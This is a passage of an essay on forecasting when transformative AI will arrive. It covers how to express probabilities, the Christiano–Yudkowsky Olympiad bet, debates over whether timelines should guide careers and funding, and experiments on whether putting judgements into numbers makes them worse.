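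Kent would have refused to give odds for some questions. He reserved the word "possible" for important events whose likelihood nobody could estimate, hoping readers would make contingency plans. He complained that policymakers wouldn't accept this. If analysts said they couldn't estimate the number of Chinese missiles in 1970, policymakers would ask what they were being paid for, or threaten to take the question to someone who knew less. Analysts once had to produce tables of guesses about other countries' future weapons, and they printed a red warning over the tables in case somebody separated them from the caveats. AI forecasters are under similar pressure to answer. But "AGI is possible by 2030" is of little help to someone who would plan differently for a 2% chance than for a 50% chance.

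A wide distribution is a different compromise, in which the forecaster gives an exact probability for each period but spreads the total over many years. Some researchers think everyone's distribution should be wide, because informed people disagree so much and few of us can tell which of them is right. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of transformative AI at 20% and another at 3%, and you trust them equally. Their medians are about 3 and 23 years away. If you combine their forecasts, the combined median is a little over seven years away, which isn't close to either of theirs. The combined forecast also gives roughly a one in nine chance that transformative AI arrives in the first year, and about the same chance that it takes more than fifty years.

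A single year doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. Early in 2026, before he moved his dates earlier, Kokotajlo gave a distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. The most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050. Most people who heard "2030" would have taken it to mean 2029 to 2031. The same forecast is clearer when divided into American presidential terms, which gives 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. People can plan around those probabilities because they know roughly how much can change between one president and the next.

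A probability distribution is still a lot to explain to a friend over dinner. "It could come before 2030 and probably will before 2040" keeps some of the spread without a graph, but it brings back the problem of what "probably" means. People can also use a wide distribution to avoid commitment. A minister who hears that anything from two to thirty years is credible may assume thirty because it suits him.

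### Critics who don't give a date

Critics who give no dates of their own can't be scored, so they avoid the embarrassment that people who publish dates risk. One critic of Yudkowsky told him that it was bad manners to attack other people's clear predictions without having publicly made any himself. Another reader defended him, saying that a median "well before 2050" was clear enough, but people disagreed about what his prediction was. That reader thought it implied about 2040, Karnofsky inferred something between 2025 and 2040, and a participant who worked from Yudkowsky's tweet about kindergarten arrived at 2028.

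Yudkowsky can show that a calculation is unsound without giving a date of his own, but he also said that the Bio Anchors dates were too late, which is a forecast. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives the report's figures as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, a rival who had said 50% by 2031 will have given arrival by that date five times the probability that the report did. Someone who said only "too late" will also deserve credit, but nobody will be able to work out how much.

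A stated probability can show what a person expects more clearly than their plans, which also reflect what is at stake. A commenter on Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* said they often act as though 10 to 15 years remain, partly because they think their work will matter most if that is true. Someone who saw only this person's plans might infer that their median estimate was 10 to 15 years.

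Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it commissioned Bio Anchors, wrote the reply in December 2021. He defends the use of uncertain numbers but doesn't address the claim that naming years harms thinking. He had already explained, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, why he found the Bio Anchors method useful despite agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He argued that if a crude approach would produce transformative AI given enough computing power, and that much power becomes affordable by a certain year, then somebody will probably have built it by then, using that approach or a cheaper one. He therefore treats the year as a soft upper limit rather than a best guess.

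Yudkowsky answered that the crude method might not work at all. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to brain size and trained the same way, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He described the assumption that it would work as tentative and probably false, while Karnofsky called a slightly modified version of that assumption "tentative and probably true". Systems descended from the GPT design have since gone far beyond GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky's view, although companies have added training methods that Yudkowsky's statement did not include.

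Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, while several people he knew had read the same report and settled on 15 years or less. He was content with this disagreement because he saw the report as one input to a judgement. He also thought people should compare a forecast with what they would otherwise have believed, which in his experience was usually that transformative AI was nowhere close and they could ignore it. By that standard he found even Moravec's old forecast impressive, since Moravec had at least recognised that something might happen within a few decades.

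His defence works better for some readers than for others. A soft limit of 2050 may alert someone who assumed AI would never matter, but someone who already expected it in 2030 might wrongly take it as a reason to relax. Karnofsky said the report gave such people no reason to change their minds, but its wording invited the misreading. In a passage he quotes, its author, Ajeya Cotra, calls its probabilities "a rough central estimate", which is much closer to a best guess than to a limit.

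### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasts of nearer events avoid some of these problems, because people find out who was right while it still matters. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found it surprisingly hard to identify one they disagreed about. One candidate came from Yudkowsky, who suggested that Christiano's views implied a higher probability than his own did that the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but under his terms Yudkowsky could be paid only when the end of the world looked close.

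Christiano and Yudkowsky chose to bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* quotes Yudkowsky as saying "My probability is at least 16%". Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds, revised his own figure and wrote "Maybe I'll go 8%". In Kent's vocabulary, Christiano's answer was "almost certainly not" and Yudkowsky's fell in a gap between two phrases. Without numbers, both men could have said "unlikely" and not noticed that Yudkowsky thought a win twice as likely as Christiano did.

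Yudkowsky's answer of "at least 16%" can't be scored, because it covers every probability from 16% to 100%. Christiano encouraged him to name a higher figure if he had one, since Yudkowsky would earn more credit for it if he was right, and later treated the answer as a flat 16%. They also had to agree on what would count. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, someone who is evidently Christiano asks for the bet to be settled on the stricter wording.

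In July 2025, OpenAI announced that, by its own evaluation, an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the model had sat two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access and written its proofs in ordinary language. The Manifold market later resolved to yes, and according to a comment on Christiano's post, he confirmed the result.

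Yudkowsky had given the outcome a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, a likelihood ratio of 0.16 / 0.08 = 2. An observer who had thought the two men equally likely to be the better forecaster, and took these numbers at face value, would now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. The Brier scores are (1 − 0.08)² = 0.85 for Christiano and (1 − 0.16)² = 0.71 for Yudkowsky, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

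One event is weak evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose such events happen 16% of the time, and one forecaster always says 16% while another always says 8%. On average, it would take nearly 90 independent questions before the results favoured the first by 20 to 1. Christiano warned in advance that the bet tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own should double. He then decided that it would be reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question. A commenter on his post gave 30% and, when asked why, could offer little more than an intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. The commenter's Brier score was 0.49, better than Christiano's or Yudkowsky's.

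Before the Olympiad, Christiano wrote that an AI winning gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Nobody was betting on the 40% figure, but it may be the most useful number in his post. He thought gold was only 8% likely, so to be consistent, a failure should lower his probability only slightly, to just under 24%. Readers could therefore see how much he expected to learn from the contest, and could hold him to it afterwards. They couldn't check whether 40% was the right figure, because the Olympiad tested only mathematics, and what the result implied about the date of transformative AI was still a matter of judgement.

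A milestone closer to transformative AI would need less of that judgement, but it would be harder to define. Even "the hardest problem" on an Olympiad paper was difficult to define, because commenters pointed out that computers can solve some problems by brute force that people find very hard. Forecasters who ask when AI will be able to do 99% of remote jobs may spend their time on the last few jobs, which people might keep for legal or personal reasons. "Powerful enough to take over the world" is closer to what most of them care about, but they could argue for years about whether AI had become that powerful.

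## The case that arrival dates matter less than the attention they get

Forecasters can spend months arguing over whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is 20% or 30%. If every reader would do the same work at either figure, that time is wasted. Some people who take the risks of AI very seriously think this is true of much of the talk about timelines, and that it also pushes people towards worse projects. Their complaint applies as much to timelines described in vague phrases as to those given in percentages.

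### Brundage's argument

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, made this case in 2022 to effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. He estimated that capable people had already spent at least dozens of person-years on AI timelines, and possibly hundreds or thousands. He had done some of this work himself and didn't want it all to stop. But he thought the returns were diminishing, and that anyone devoting a career to the subject should have very good answers to his objections.

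People had worked on timelines partly to plan better and partly to show that AGI was a legitimate concern. Brundage thought they had largely achieved the second aim. Surveys showed that AI researchers considered AGI plausible this century, a co-author of the leading AI textbook had written a book that took it seriously, and government reports had mentioned it without dismissing it. He thought a slightly better survey was unlikely to persuade anyone who had dismissed all that. He also didn't think governments needed everyone to agree, since people disagree even about what current AI can do and still reduce its risks.

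His best evidence on planning was his own experience. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, because they knew what their own company and others were working on. They were right, but that didn't help them prepare much. Somebody still had to examine each system once it existed, look for risks that nobody could have anticipated, and alert people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. He saw no reason why AGI would be very different. In about a decade of AI policy work, he had seen few cases where a more confident timeline would have helped much.

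He accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away, but he thought most of the right actions were the same between those extremes. He thought companies should assess the risks of their systems more rigorously and coordinate with one another, governments should start on serious regulation, and researchers should do basic safety work, all as quickly as possible.

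But nobody can do all of these things at once, and Brundage's list doesn't help people choose between them. One safety researcher replied that with five years left they would scale up the best existing methods, with ten they would look for new ideas, and with twenty they would put more effort into mentoring people and building the field. They guessed that a quarter to a half of safety researchers would find better timelines useful in this way. Another commenter pointed out that if the chance of AGI within ten years doubles, it is worth paying twice as much for a safeguard that only matters if AGI arrives by then. Brundage conceded that if he rewrote the essay, he would probably mention very expensive projects, such as funding a preferred AI company, as a prominent counterexample.

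### Why Brundage changed his mind

Brundage withdrew part of his argument when he left OpenAI in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he says he used to tell effective altruists that forecasting wasn't necessarily the best use of their time, but has changed his mind. He argues that most policymakers won't act unless a situation seems urgent, so if it is urgent, somebody has to explain credibly why. His example is COVID, which followed many warnings about pandemic preparedness.

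He gave up only his view that forecasts had little further use in persuading people. He still says, in the same passage, that many of the policies governments should adopt don't depend much on the exact timeline. A forecast might therefore be valuable because it gets a minister to act, even if it doesn't change what the minister should do.

COVID is an awkward example for Brundage. The people who warned about pandemics couldn't have said when the next one would start, and many governments did little until people were dying. That may show that undated warnings don't work. It may also show that officials respond only to events, in which case better forecasts of AGI won't make them act either. Brundage seems aware of this problem, since he writes that policy could still move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous, and he wants to study why some issues come to seem urgent when others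 don't.

Two months later Brundage was giving much more urgent advice. In *Time's Up For AI Policy* (2024), he wrote that AI would almost certainly outperform people in nearly every cognitive domain within the next few years. He told anyone who could help govern it to do so immediately or in the next few months, and not to plan for an impact several years away. That was sensible advice for people who could influence the laws and codes then under negotiation, but worse for people who had nothing useful to offer yet. Someone who ignored it and started a two-year project that December would be finishing about now, with plenty of AI policy still undecided.

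### Projects that would peak in 2029

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argues that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close, and that they should therefore get on with solutions. She thinks a plan so fragile that every new forecast matters to it is probably too finicky to be worth pursuing. In her view, a pause makes sense whether AGI is two years away or ten, so she doesn't need to know which.

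She also thinks forecasts lead people to make bad decisions. She has seen people give up projects that might not reach their peak until 2029, then spend "a few precious months" looking for something faster. What they find is usually worse, or they would have been doing it already. She thinks they are wrong to ignore the good a project does before its peak, and wrong to treat the median year as a deadline when their own forecast gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives later.

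In the comments, Elmore explains that a dispute within PauseAI inspired the 2029 example. Some supporters thought protests and local organising were too slow and wanted to concentrate on going viral on social media. She was a party to that dispute and doesn't say how many people behaved this way, so the example shows how the mistake happens but is weak evidence of how common it is. Some people who came to her for career advice also took for granted that a PhD was out of the question. She replies that PhD students can have an impact before graduating, because the job is flexible and they have plenty of students nearby to organise.

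In the most popular reply, a commenter called tlevin agreed that people rely too much on the median year but named several decisions that depend on timing. Campaigners need to know whether the current American administration will still be in office when governments make the most important choices about AI. Donors have to decide whether to spend their money now or invest it, and students have to decide whether they can spend years away from direct work on AI. Technical researchers would like to know whether the systems that matter most will resemble today's. Another commenter, OscarD, gave the narrower example of someone who wants to specialise in influencing one American party. The more likely superintelligence is to arrive before January 2029, he argued, the more that person should favour the Republicans.

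Most of these decisions depend on a few broad possibilities, and small changes in a forecast rarely affect them. David Manheim wrote that if AI is going to cause 90% unemployment, the same policies are needed whether that takes five years or seven, although the difference matters to the politics. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 that many people should reconsider their plans, but he saw no reason to change them from month to month. He also thought many people should keep building skills and organisations that would be useful in the 2030s, because they might have ten times as much influence by then. A tenfold gain in influence would outweigh the risk of being too late unless that risk was 90% or higher.

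Elmore's own campaign may depend on timing more than she acknowledges. One commenter cited Carl Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. Elmore thinks trying to time a campaign like this is too clever. She expects alarming incidents to help only if people have already heard of a pause and see it as the remedy. Another commenter supported her by citing a finding that American presidents gain influence in Congress by winning votes there. That is good evidence that winning helps, but it doesn't show what happens to a campaign that asks for a pause early and loses.

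### Two projects and an annual chance

Suppose a researcher can do only one of two projects. One takes two years and is worth 4 units, and the other takes six years and is worth 10. Each has value only if she finishes it before transformative AI arrives. If the annual chance of arrival is *h*, the two-year project has an expected value of 4(1 − *h*)², and the six-year project has an expected value of 10(1 − *h*)⁶.

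The six-year project is better as long as 10(1 − *h*)⁴ is greater than 4, which is true until *h* reaches about 20.5%. At that point the median wait is only about three years.

| Annual chance | Median wait | Two-year project | Six-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 3.61 | 7.35 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 3.24 | 5.31 |
| 15% | 4.3 years | 2.89 | 3.77 |
| 20.5% | 3.0 years | 2.53 | 2.52 |
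| 30% | 1.9 years | 1.96 | 1.18 |

At 15%, the longer project would end well after the researcher's median year, and she would have only a 38% chance of finishing it in time. She should still choose it, because 38% of 10 (3.8) is more than 72% of 4 (2.9). If she refused to start anything that ended after the median, she would lose almost a quarter of her expected value, so Elmore's complaint about treating the median as a deadline is correct here.

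The longer project does even better if it produces something useful along the way. Suppose it gives 1 unit at the end of each of the first five years and 5 at the end of the sixth, while the shorter one gives 2 units at the end of each year. Even at a 30% annual chance, the longer project is then worth about 2.5 and the shorter one about 2.4. A slow project with early results is therefore much safer than one, such as a book, that is useful only once it is finished.

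Writing a book may still be worthwhile even if transformative AI could arrive soon. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord says he once thought there wasn't time to write another one. But a book needs about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the project keeps about 80% of its value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time once they allow for AI.

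The example leaves out one advantage of finishing early. If few people work on AI safety now and many will later, the same work may be worth more today. *Timelines to what* gives a similar reason for hesitating over a master's degree, comparing the choice to a fire, where it is better to turn up at once with a weaker hose. At a 15% annual chance, the two-year project would match the six-year one if finishing early made it about 31% more valuable, which could easily happen in a neglected field. If there were also a supply of equally good two-year projects, three in a row would be worth more than the six-year one at any annual chance.

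### What a better forecast is worth

Now suppose the researcher thinks *h* is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. If she has to choose without learning more, she picks the six-year project, which is worth about 3.25 on average, compared with 2.60 for the two-year project. If she could learn the true value first, she would choose the six-year project at 10% and the two-year project at 30%. Her expected value would rise to about 3.64, a gain of 12%. This expected gain from learning a fact before choosing is called the value of information.

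The forecast's value to her comes entirely from the chance that it will change her choice. If she thought *h* was either 6% or 12%, learning that it was 12% rather than 6% would roughly halve the median wait, from 11 years to a little over 5, but she would choose the six-year project either way, so the forecast would be worth nothing. Moving from 19% to 22% shortens the median by only six months but changes which project is better. Even then the forecast is worth little, because the projects are almost equally good at those odds. A forecast is most useful to someone who is unsure which side of the threshold she is on and could be a long way past it.

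No forecaster can tell her the true annual chance. Suppose she asks one to choose between 10% and 30%, and the forecaster is right three times out of four. If the answer is 30%, the two-year project becomes slightly better, and her overall gain from asking is about 1%. If the forecaster is right less than about 73% of the time, the forecast doesn't help her, because she should stick to the longer project whatever the answer. This supports Brundage's original argument, in which he assumed that any extra confidence would come from sources such as expert surveys and trends, not a message from the future.

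If she has to put off both projects until a perfect forecast is ready, a delay of about eight months cancels the whole benefit. But one published forecast can help thousands of people with similar choices, so producing it may be worth the team's effort even if each reader gains very little. Following every update is harder to justify, because each reader spends their own time on it. Elmore aims her criticism mostly at that habit, and she exempts *AI 2027* and people planning their own careers.

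*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* makes a similar criticism of forecasting as a whole. It was written by someone who was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and who admits that he would gain status if people found forecasting useful. He later guessed that forecasting had received about $100 million in grants and investments, and thought the results hadn't justified it. One reply put the AI-related spending at perhaps $10 million a year, and only if projects such as *AI 2027* and METR were included. Both figures are rough guesses. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as forecasting, since METR's measurements would be useful even if nobody predicted when transformative AI would arrive.

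### When everyone follows the same forecast

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment (how to make AI do what people want), argues that even a completely correct consensus about when transformative AI will arrive would produce the wrong mix of projects if everyone followed it separately. Each funder would pay for the top few projects on the same list, without checking what the others had already covered. If the list favoured projects that help within ten years, projects that need thirty years would get no money.

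In the two-project example, suppose everyone agrees that the annual chance is 22%. The two-year project is then worth 2.43 and the six-year project 2.25, so every funder acting alone pays for a two-year project. But if a second two-year project adds even 10% less than the first, it is worth 2.19, and the second funder should have chosen the six-year project. Each funder responded sensibly to a correct forecast, but they also needed to know what the others were funding.

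Benson-Tilsen thinks the shortage then sustains itself. People don't propose slow projects because they don't expect anyone to pay for them, and funders see few good proposals and conclude they aren't missing much. His own median for AGI was about 2075, which is very late compared with the forecasts of late 2026, but his argument works for any date people agree on. However, he assumes that everyone will die if AGI comes within five years, which makes slow work more attractive to him than to someone who thinks a rushed effort might succeed.

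Ord also suspects that people who work on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, but that specialists may be betting on it rather than just preparing for it. He says he isn't sure, because it is hard to find out what everyone is working on. Nobody has counted how many slow projects have gone unfunded.

### Where effort counts most

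People often defend a focus on early dates by saying that their work would matter most if AGI came soon, because few others would have had time to prepare and the danger of AI taking over would be greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Mia Taylor, challenges this argument by comparing worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the later worlds, people concerned about AI have more time to raise money, train researchers and work out what to do.

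Taylor and MacAskill argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, a consideration they think others have neglected. To estimate the chance that it would go well, they multiply the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, ending up with people in charge whose values are good enough, and avoiding later mistakes about what is valuable. For 2027, Taylor gives 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 21%. She gets 27% for 2035 but only 14% for 2045, mainly because she and MacAskill expect authoritarian countries, especially China, to have more influence by then.

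On Taylor's figures, someone should focus on the 2027 world only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 world. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54%. Neither threshold accounts for how likely each world is. The authors think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet these thresholds, but donors probably won't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. For work that tries to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups carried out with AI, the authors tentatively favour focusing on arrival dates more than ten years away.

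The percentages deserve little weight. MacAskill and Taylor call some of them "illegible guesses" and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 ahead. MacAskill's value for the 2027 world is about a fifth of Taylor's, largely because he puts the chance of good enough values at 16% and she puts it at 57%. Their main point, which doesn't depend on the figures, is that people who say their work matters most if AGI comes soon have to consider what kind of future they would be saving, as well as how much they could reduce the risk.

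Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, weighs many of the same considerations but leans toward the opposite conclusion. He suggests focusing on 30th-percentile timelines, meaning the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. One of his reasons is that people who prepare for an early date can usually change course if it passes, but those who prepare for a late date can't recover the lost time if AGI comes sooner. Using the 30th percentile as a deadline for every project would be a mistake. At a 15% annual chance, it is just over two years away, so the deadline would rule out the six-year project even though that project is the better choice. Delaney calls his rule very simplistic and accepts that people should in theory weigh the effects of their work across all possible dates.

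He also points out that people with the same timeline can choose what to work on for opposite reasons. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, and should prepare for that. Someone who thinks it is almost certain may see hope only if AGI takes a long time, and should work on whatever would help then. They disagree about how dangerous AGI is, and a more accurate date wouldn't settle that.

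MacAskill and Taylor don't support Brundage's claim that most good actions are the same across a reasonable range of dates. They think outreach to school pupils, support for junior politicians and work on AI safety in China are all more valuable if AGI comes later, while detailed plans that use existing techniques are more valuable if it comes soon. They deliberately leave out how likely each date is, so anyone who acts on their analysis has to factor in those probabilities. On Taylor's figures, a donor who could reduce the risk equally whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2035 should favour 2035 if the two dates are equally likely, but 2027 if it is twice as likely as 2035. A change as large as the three-year shift in Lifland's median could reasonably alter what such a donor funds, even if most smaller updates could not.

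## Whether putting a judgement into numbers makes it worse

Yudkowsky's fear that his probabilities would be "stupider" than his intuitions is a claim about psychology, so experiments can help to test it. A number might leave out something the intuition contained, or the effort of finding a number might make the judgement itself worse. Researchers have studied both possibilities, though more often by asking people to rate jams or identify a bank robber than by asking them to forecast technology.

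### What rounding throws away

The largest dataset comes from the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament that identified the first superforecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, volunteers gave percentages on questions chosen by an American intelligence research agency, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) took 888,328 of these forecasts, from 1,832 people on 380 questions, and worked out how accurate they would have been if they had been given in words. They sorted the percentages into categories, replaced each with the midpoint of its category and graded the forecasts again. With three categories, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. If people can't tell 70% from 80%, this rounding should do little harm, and if they are overconfident, it might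 even help.

Rounding made the forecasts worse on average. The table gives the original Brier scores (lower is better) and the average percentage by which rounding worsened them.

| Forecasters | Brier score, exact numbers | Seven official phrases | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
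| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

For most people's forecasts, these results support Kent's scheme of phrases with fixed meanings nearly as well as they support numbers. An untrained forecaster who used the seven phrases that American intelligence agencies now recommend would have lost half a percent of her accuracy, which hardly anyone would notice. The large losses come from vaguer language such as "we judge that", which tells readers only that something is more likely than not and so amounts to using two categories.

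The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their errors were small before rounding. If one of them gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to about 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal categories, raises the score to 0.005, which is nearly thirteen times as bad but still excellent. The superforecasters' median loss in that column was only about 10%.

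Differences between small probabilities matter more when the chance recurs every year. That lowest category covers every annual chance from zero to 14%. At a constant 1% a year, the median wait for transformative AI is 69 years, and at 14% it is less than five. A vocabulary that does almost no harm on a question about next month's election could therefore leave out most of what a planner wants to know about AGI, provided the forecaster can tell 1% from 14%. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, accepted in an email to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be justified, but she objected that broad categories discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

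The average superforecaster could make use of about eleven categories of probability. Numeracy, education and thinking style predicted almost nothing about this ability once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. People who had received an hour's training in probability, people who worked in teams and people who answered more questions all made finer distinctions. The last result may be partly statistical, since small losses in accuracy are easier to detect in a longer record.

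These forecasters' numbers contained information that words would have lost, which answers the worry that the detail is arbitrary. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's worry that putting a judgement into numbers makes it worse, because every forecaster started with a percentage and the tournament had no comparison group that wasn't asked for one.

### Asking people for the number

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) comes closer to the comparison he would need. The researchers put 35 questions to 208 national security officials and 1,561 people recruited online. Thirty questions had factual answers, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and five asked about the next six months. Each person was randomly assigned to answer in percentages or to choose from seven phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain". To grade both groups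 on the same scale, the researchers sorted the percentages under the seven phrases, averaged the percentages under each phrase for each question, and used those averages for both groups.

The people who gave percentages were less accurate, with Brier scores 14% higher among the officials and 11% higher online. Officials who used numbers gave answers that were on average 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used phrases, and this overconfidence accounted for the gap in accuracy.

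That is the best experimental support for Yudkowsky's claim in this literature, and it comes from researchers who mostly favour numbers. It is harder to say how much of the result is due to the numbers. Someone may keep "remote" for things she considers nearly impossible, although the survey used it for anything up to 14%. If so, the people who answered in words were more certain than the researchers assumed when scoring them. When the researchers tried other readings of the phrases, the officials' gap shrank to between 6% and 11%. Picking the fifth phrase out of seven is also much like giving a number, so the experiment compared a fine scale with a coarse one, and neither group simply acted on a feeling.

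The researchers found no significant difference between numbers and phrases among people who scored better than the median, and suggest that the problem mainly affects careless or unmotivated respondents. But they selected this group by its scores, so if giving numbers pushes some people into the worse half, leaving that half out hides some of the harm.

The tournament data suggest the same weakness in extreme forecasts. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the most extreme forecasts of people who weren't superforecasters, accuracy fell on average but improved slightly on the typical question. Average accuracy also improved under a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A claim to be 95% sure of AGI by 2030 ought to worry people more than a claim to be 30% sure, because the number is more likely to go beyond what the forecaster's judgement supports.

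Training probably helps, even the two minutes of it that Friedman gave his overconfident officials. Experience may help too, but the evidence on professionals conflicts. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser cite a large study of intelligence estimates by Mandel and Barnes, which found that the analysts, unlike Friedman's officials, were underconfident on the whole.

### Reading someone else's number

Using a number also affects how readers understand a judgement. In 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. Yudkowsky's tweet about kindergarten used the same ambiguous phrase.

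Critics of numbers fear that "30%" would have been worse, because it would have made a guess look scientific and encouraged the president to act on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this with invented military decisions, including a raid to rescue three hostages. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if they were, soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% in place of those words. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the raid and for waiting for more information.

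Numbers made some readers more cautious. In a sample of 199 officials who saw only this scenario, average support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among people online, support also fell by about half a point across all the scenarios. Among the other 208 officials, the overall difference was tiny and could easily have been due to chance.

The researchers don't know why this happened. One possibility is that readers find it easier to combine probabilities when they are given as numbers. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of getting them out make a 52% chance of success, and if the raid failed, the captors would almost certainly kill the hostages. Readers told "likely" and "very likely" might not realise that the odds of success are close to even. Another possibility is that people dislike acting on percentages, which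 would itself be a bias. Caution isn't always wise, either. An official who responds to "30% by 2030" by asking for another report may be making the mistake that the forecaster hoped to prevent.

Still, the result counts against Yudkowsky's complaint that invented odds give weak reasoning too much authority. The odds didn't stop these readers from asking questions. But all of them had also read that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information, a caveat that a newspaper headline about AGI may leave out.

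### Jam, basketball and faces

Other experiments tested how explaining a judgement affects it. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert ratings than those who just tasted and rated. In a second study, 243 students chose among psychology courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every piece of information about every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

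The experts on the courses were students who had already taken them. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, giving reasons had the weaker effect in that study, with no significant difference from the control group on one of the main comparisons. Evaluating everything did more harm, apparently because it led students to give trivial details as much weight as important ones.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) explain that people asked for reasons may give whichever ones come easily to mind and then change their attitude to fit them. A taster might say she likes a jam because it is chunky, since chunkiness is easy to describe, and then rank the chunkiest jam higher. Similarly, a forecaster asked why she expects AGI around 2032 might mention a rising test score because it is easy to quote, and then change her date to fit the score, although her original feeling also reflected months of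 watching AI systems fail at ordinary tasks.

Wilson and colleagues also assume that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. That seems fair for jam, because the students could taste it and had years of experience eating it. If the original preference is poor, thinking about it may improve it. Anyone who argues that explaining spoils a good intuition about AGI therefore needs some reason to believe that the intuition was good.

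In 1999 the psychologists Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine reported a study in which self-described basketball experts predicted games in the American college championship. Those who analysed their reasons first picked fewer winners. The experts had watched many games and presumably had a feel for the teams that they couldn't fully explain. That makes the study a better analogy for Yudkowsky than the one about jam, although basketball fans, unlike him, soon learn whether they were right.

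Singleton, Reade and Brown, in *Going with your Gut*, studied 150 people who forecast the scores of all 380 English Premier League matches in the 2017/18 season. When people revised a forecast before kick-off, they tended to make it worse, and they generally changed the number of goals by too much. Their original forecasts were also numbers, so the harm came from revising them. In the Good Judgment Project, by contrast, people who revised more often tended to make more finely graded forecasts, although that link weakened once the researchers accounted for other traits. A political forecaster may revise in response to news, such as an election being called off, whereas a football fan may revise without any new information.

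Describing a face can also make people worse at recognising it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In the original 1990 experiment, people watched a film of a bank robbery and half of them wrote a description of the robber. Those who did were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) describes how dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment because later studies had suggested that the effect was smaller.

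The organisers got the order of the tasks wrong at first. In 31 laboratories, participants described the robber straight after the film, spent twenty minutes on a crossword and then saw the line-up. The description reduced correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. After one laboratory noticed the mistake, 22 of the laboratories repeated the experiment with the crossword first, so that participants described the robber just before they saw the line-up. This time the reduction was 16 points. Alogna and colleagues therefore confirmed the effect, but changing the order of two tasks made it four times as large.

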